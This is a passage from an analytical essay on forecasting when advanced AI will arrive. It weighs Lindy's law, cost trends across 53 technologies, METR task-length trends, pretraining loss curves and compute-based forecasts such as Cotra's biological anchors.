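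In this version, "as long again" is the median remaining life, and the average is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead assumes that the average remaining life is proportional to age, and shows that this also leads to a power law. If the average remaining life equals the age, a = 2 and the tail is lighter. People often confuse the two versions, although they give different forecasts.

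Fallenstein and Mennen had already applied this reasoning to AI in *Predicting AGI* (2013), using a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers have a clear path to AGI. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), their median was about 60 years, roughly the age of the field. They pointed out, as quoted in MIRI's *New Paper*, that such a distribution justifies more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed one with the same median, because early arrival is more probable. With a median of 20 years, an insight of unknown difficulty has a 33% chance of arriving within ten years, compared with 0.1% in the basic scaling model.

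Scott Alexander made a similar argument in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm and large language models can never become AGI. The transformer, the design behind these models, was nine years old, so Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years for an advance of similar importance, and a 25% chance of one within three years (1 − 9/12 = 25%). For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

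Alexander's arithmetic matches a = 1 and b = 9. It is a good reply to anyone who treats "we need a new idea" as proof of a long wait, because it makes an early arrival plausible. But a late arrival is still plausible, since the same curve gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

The answer depends on which advance the wait is counted from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, which would give a median of two years, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, which would give 59. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, Lindy's law would have given a median of nine more years, but deep learning took another 34. The law gave a delay of at least that length a 21% chance, so the example doesn't refute it, but it does show that a single gap gives a forecaster little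 information.

We may not be asking at a random moment either. If people start to discuss new paradigms when the current one seems to be running out, the time elapsed is a poor guide to the time remaining. The next paradigm also might not be the one AGI needs. If it has a 50% chance of being the right one, the chance of getting it within three years falls to just over 12%.

Alexander considered the objection that researchers find the easiest ideas first. He replied that growing fields add researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He therefore expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Another objection is that a new paradigm takes time to become useful. For example, ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. He thinks most of those years went into scaling up, and companies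 could give a new method large amounts of computing power immediately. That seems plausible if the method runs well on existing chips.

A reader who replied on Astral Codex Ten said they would be more open to such forecasts if supporters compared them with the many failed predictions of past technologies and explained why the same blind spots couldn't recur. Supporters can't use Lindy's law to meet this request, because it uses no information about what the missing idea is or why anyone should find it.

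### How long a trend lasts

Alexander also argued that even if AI needs a new paradigm, finding it may cause little delay. He expects companies to look for a replacement only when scaling stops working, find one after a few months of confusion, and continue from where they left off.

With a one-in-five chance of growth stopping for good halfway, the 90th percentile in the scaling model was about 230 years. If growth instead resumes at its old rate once somebody finds a new paradigm, and that wait follows Lindy's law with a median of nine years, the 90th percentile falls to about 32 years. The average is still infinite because a few waits are extremely long. But a shortcut that restarts growth removes most of the practical delay, even if finding it takes years instead of months.

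In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published the same month, Alexander applied Lindy's law to the trend itself. Counting from 2019, the scaling era was seven years old, so he wrote that one might expect it to last seven more years on average, with a 22% chance of ending within two. He offered this only as a default for people who treat AI progress as a black box, and thought it would be better to understand what drives the trend.

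The 22% chance of the trend ending within two years is right if seven years is the median, since 2/9 is 22%. If seven years were the average, the Pareto exponent a would be 2 and the chance would be 40%. Alexander admitted he didn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

Even under the more favourable version, the trend has only a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years, as the scaling model requires. It has a 78% chance of lasting the two years needed to reach a nearer threshold. Scaling is therefore a much better reason for a narrow forecast when the time left to reach the goal is short compared with how long the trend has already held.

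Forecasters who use trends seem to accept this. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) describes Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was four years away, with a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years, so the 90th percentile was more than six times the median. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI had a median 12 years away and a 90th percentile of 100 years, a ratio of about 8. The same ratio is 1.3 in the basic scaling model, 3.3 for an insight with a known hazard rate, and 9 for one with an unknown rate and a = 1.

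Ord warns that if Kokotajlo summed up this forecast as "4 years", almost everyone would take it to mean three to five years. The scaling model would give about that range for a four-year median with the same relative spread, if the forecaster knew the threshold and the trend was certain to last.

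## How well scaling trends have predicted dates

A trend gives a narrow forecast only if it lasts and the forecaster can tell how fast it is moving. Outside AI, people have recorded the prices of transistors, solar panels and many other products for decades, so we can check how often both conditions hold.

### Costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. These range from DNA sequencing and memory chips to milk, beer and a long list of industrial chemicals. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a *random walk with drift*:

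y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the log of the cost in year t, μ is the yearly drift, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the cost one year, the forecast is for the usual decline to resume from the higher cost, not for a return to the old trend line.

To test the model, they picked a past date, estimated the drift using only the six years of costs up to that date, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts. If the model is right, the average squared error τ years ahead should grow roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift. The table gives the square root of this sum, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's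 noise.

| Years ahead | Drift known exactly | Drift estimated from 20 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.0 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the model first predicted, because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. They found little evidence of heavy tails. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to spoil the forecasts as a group.

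Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this. These results support Kokotajlo's view that people extending a trend needn't add time for the planning fallacy.

However, Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and dropped 13 that were not. Their results therefore apply only to technologies that turned out to improve. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out, and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

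A small error in forecasting cost can be a large error in time when costs fall slowly. The error in years is the error in log cost divided by the drift, which is the average yearly fall in log cost. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on the log scale, with yearly noise of 0.24. Solar panel costs fell by only 0.10 a year, with noise of 0.15. For a ten-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes, the typical error is about 2.5 years for transistors and 8 years for solar panels.

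Technologies that improve faster are also noisier, so a fast trend isn't always much better for predicting dates. For a goal 20 years away, the threshold-crossing model gives a standard deviation of 4.5 years in the arrival date when a year's noise equals a year's progress. This rises to almost nine years if the forecaster has to estimate the average rate of progress from 20 years of data, and good and bad years cluster as they did for these technologies.

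Costs often fall as manufacturers gain experience. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, which suggests that knowing how much people will produce adds little to a forecast.

### Solar power

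In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, which would bring it to around $0.15 by 2030. They gave a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula also gives a 5% chance of a 2030 price below $0.03.

Official projections of solar installations were mostly too low. The Economist reported in 2024 that the International Energy Agency had expected world capacity to grow from 23 gigawatts in 2009 to 244 in 2030. Capacity reached 244 gigawatts in 2016, fourteen years early. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, not as forecasts, so new subsidies may explain some of the gap. But the agency underestimated growth repeatedly. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander reproduces a chart by A.E. Hoekstra in which each year's projection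 shows growth levelling off, but actual growth continues as before.

In that Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander argues that every exponential trend must eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*, but usually not when somebody decides it has gone on long enough. He gives a similar example from birth rates, where the United Nations kept projecting that steady declines would slow.

He picked these cases because people had said too early that the trends were ending. The essay also includes the airspeed record, a trend that did end. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He suggests that governments and companies had too little reason to pay for anything faster.

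### Mathematics tests and the Olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores on several tests. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of these problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%.

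Progress was also faster than forecast on two of the other tests, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers could correctly label pictures altered to fool them.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for school students. The panel included *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) and experts in AI and other fields. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025 and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

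| Milestone | Forecasters | Expected | Arrived | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half of MATH | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years too late |
| Olympiad gold | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 | 5 years too late |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 | 10 years too late |

These forecasts combined extrapolation with judgment. The forecasters could see that AI was improving, but had to estimate how quickly a low test score would become a high one. This is difficult because scores can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

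Minerva also shows how hard it is to separate scaling from ideas. It was a very large language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers. It solved about a third of the MATH problems when it gave one answer to each, and 50.3% when it generated many answers and chose the most common. This simple idea raised the score by more than the forecasters had expected from a whole year of progress.

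### METR's task lengths

METR, which evaluates AI models, wanted a measure that can keep rising after models get full marks on ordinary tests. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists the lengths for several models. The last column works out the doubling time from each pair of neighbouring models.

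| Model | Released | Task length | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |

Estimates based on two models each are noisy, but all three are shorter than seven months. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, four models released in 2025 reached the task lengths predicted by METR's original trend one to three months early.

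One to three months is a small error, but a change in the doubling time matters more for distant goals. METR had used its trend to predict when AI could do many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, so GPT-5's three hours would have to double 5.8 times. That would take until about the end of 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, or mid-2027 with a four-month one.

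The METR trend also measures success on tasks that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside those companies. An extrapolation for September 2026 gave tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts one index of AI ability into another, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But a forecaster could predict the METR number correctly and still be wrong about when AI will do a particular job.

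METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported rapid improvement in these capabilities, but its full title also describes them as "getting harder to measure".

### The Wharton curve

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, University of Pennsylvania) challenged METR's exponential trend by fitting a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models. A sigmoid grows fastest at its *inflection point*, after which growth slows. The paper put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

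This implies a ceiling not much above four hours. A sigmoid of the kind they used levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, and in the data they had, the best models of mid-2025 could do tasks of about two hours.

The newest model in the Wharton paper's data came out on 19 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and METR's estimate for it was 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, had reported that estimate a month before the paper came out. The next model released after the analysis was also above the curve, and Alexander put the paper first in his list of plateaus that people had called too early.

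The sigmoid had fitted the existing data much better than METR's exponential, but the comparison was unfair. Ge and colleagues measured errors in task length itself, so a 20% error for a model with a two-hour task length counted far more than a tenfold error for a model with a two-second task length. The curve's shape therefore depended largely on the last few models. METR had measured proportional errors, which weight all models similarly.

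Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, but argued that such a small dataset couldn't rule out a plateau. The next model did not refute that argument. A sigmoid and an exponential look nearly identical until the sigmoid starts to bend, which is also why people so often misplace the bend.

### Pretraining loss

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The model gives each possible token a probability. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the model's *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%.

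Loss should be ideal for predictions based on scaling trends. Researchers have found that it falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power and data, so a laboratory can train small models and use the results to predict a large model's loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), posted by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The values below are from a summary of the post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

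| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further doubling of computing power reduces the loss by less.

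At 0.022 a year, falling from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, until about the start of 2030. OpenAI reached 0.76 in 2026, more than three years early. The threshold-crossing model assumes that the average growth rate never changes, so its ordinary yearly noise could not have produced a surprise like this.

No outsider could have made that forecast, because OpenAI had kept the figures private. The forecast also depends on which years the line starts from. The loss fell by 0.08 in about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Extending that rate would have predicted a loss of 0.76 in early 2025, more than a year too early. Compared with that drop, the flat period that followed was the unusual one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

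The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump happened because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, with much more computing power available than it had been using. If so, an obstacle caused the flat period and its removal caused the sudden fall. The acceleration would then be partly a delayed return to the earlier trend, and the next few years needn't be as fast.

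Mowshowitz also mentions a possible problem with the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, the loss would have looked flatter in 2024 than it was, and the later acceleration would be less than sevenfold. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admitted the test sample was small.

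Even with these doubts, the data suggest that scaling does not reliably produce results on schedule. The largest error was that progress came sooner than the trend predicted, although people usually worry that a trend will run out. A forecaster who had allowed only for delays would have missed this.

### From lower loss to new abilities

Predicting a model's loss is also not enough to predict what it will be able to do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems.

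On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this leaves out, using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones were better, and the rate of improvement was about 52% of the rate for the best open models overall (with a 95% range of 35 to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure of, progress would continue at about half its rate even if loss stopped falling.

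Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its graph. Pachocki likewise said that something important may happen at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but not what. The date is also uncertain. From 0.76, the loss would reach that range in five or six months at the rate since February 2026, but in about three to four years at the earlier rate.

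### Forecasts from computing power

For decades before anyone trained a large language model, people tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the trend in computing power with an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. They reached very different dates.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date for human-level or transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
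| Hans Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 |
| Shane Legg | about 2010 | 2028 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 (median) |

Moravec, a roboticist, first estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match a brain, and thought a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010. In 2000, IBM built one that could do about 12 trillion. The hardware arrived ten years early. Moravec had predicted the trend well enough, but not that nobody would know how to write or train a program that would make the computer think like a person.

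Cotra tried to fix this by estimating the computing power needed to *train* a suitable AI system, not just to run one. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* outlines, her method starts with the brain's computing power and estimates how much training a neural network of that size would need. It then reduces this amount over time to allow for better algorithms. Cotra used several estimates of the training required and gave most weight to the ones she found more plausible.

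Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up. Progress did come largely from bigger data centres, and she came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her big error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the figure was closer to 200%.

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that error came from algorithms. Most of the rest came from computing power, partly because companies ran training for longer, which the model did not include.

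Errors in the growth rate compound, so they change the predicted dates a lot. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at a factor of about a trillion. Closing it would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but under 12 at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into a similar model by Tom Davidson, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a real goal than on a simple benchmark. But later research found that algorithms improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already made most of the possible gains.

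The rate is still hard to estimate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with the methods and data of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold, or about 88% a year, which is much less than 200%. Patel and Han used little computing power and fairly easy tests, so the gains may be larger for leading models.

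Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain quantities. Six years later, forecasters commonly expected dates so early that the model had given them less than a 10% chance.

A reader who replied on Astral Codex Ten doubted that one number was to blame, suggesting that social pressure may have already made a date around 2050 seem reasonable. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to get a similar answer. Nobody can test this, but the risk exists in any model whose builder has to guess several inputs.

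Yudkowsky had criticised the forecast at the time for another reason. He argued that there was more than one route to AI, so if computing power alone would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a different approach first. So far he seems right that AI would come sooner, but because the existing approach advanced faster than forecast rather than because a new one replaced it.

### Whether the trends depend on new ideas

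Algorithmic progress looks like a smooth rate in these models, but it consists of ideas that researchers had to find. Some people take the smoothness as evidence that researchers will keep finding enough ideas. Others think it hides how much progress depends on insight, and that the trend could fail if researchers don't find the next idea.

Ge and colleagues make the second argument mathematically. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, pretraining and reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. When one slows, growth in the other can keep the total rising. They prove that a series of such sigmoids, evenly spaced in time, produces roughly exponential growth until the last one slows, followed by a plateau. On this view, extending METR's trend means predicting that breakthroughs will continue. Their fit put reasoning's inflection point in June 2026.

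OpenAI's data match the first part of this account. Mowshowitz points out that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, mainly from teaching models to reason. Pretraining alone would have looked like a plateau, even though the task lengths METR measures were growing rapidly. But progress did not level off when the paper expected gains from reasoning to slow, and pretraining began improving models again.

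The timing of progress at different companies also suggests that particular ideas matter. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on a combined index of AI ability roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it adopted the same kind of training later, not because AI was helping with research, as some people thought. If so, a single advance produced both accelerations, and a forecaster shouldn't expect the rate to double again every year.

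Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on every measure. Progress was steady on a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies may not have trained their models for conditions like these.

A series of small improvements can make progress look more regular than it is. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Starting in early 2025, they cut the record from about 214 seconds to 39.9, mostly in steps of a few per cent or less. In October 2026, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints about which tokens usually follow short sequences (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). That one idea made training about six times as fast, while all the earlier steps together had made it about five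 times as fast. The hints may help large models much less, but nothing in the earlier steps would have led a forecaster to expect such a large speedup.

The 53 technologies are the best evidence for the more optimistic reading. Each also needed inventions, but forecasts from their trends still had errors of a predictable size. The growing number of AI researchers may help too, as Alexander argued about new paradigms.

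But AI's own record is short. Suppose new sources of growth have twice arrived in time to keep its trend going, first reasoning in 2024 and then better pretraining in 2026. Laplace's rule, applied this time to successes, gives a 75% chance that the next one will also arrive in time, but only a 50% chance that the next three all will. A trend that had continued through ten such changes, as Moore's law arguably has, would have a 79% chance of continuing through three more.
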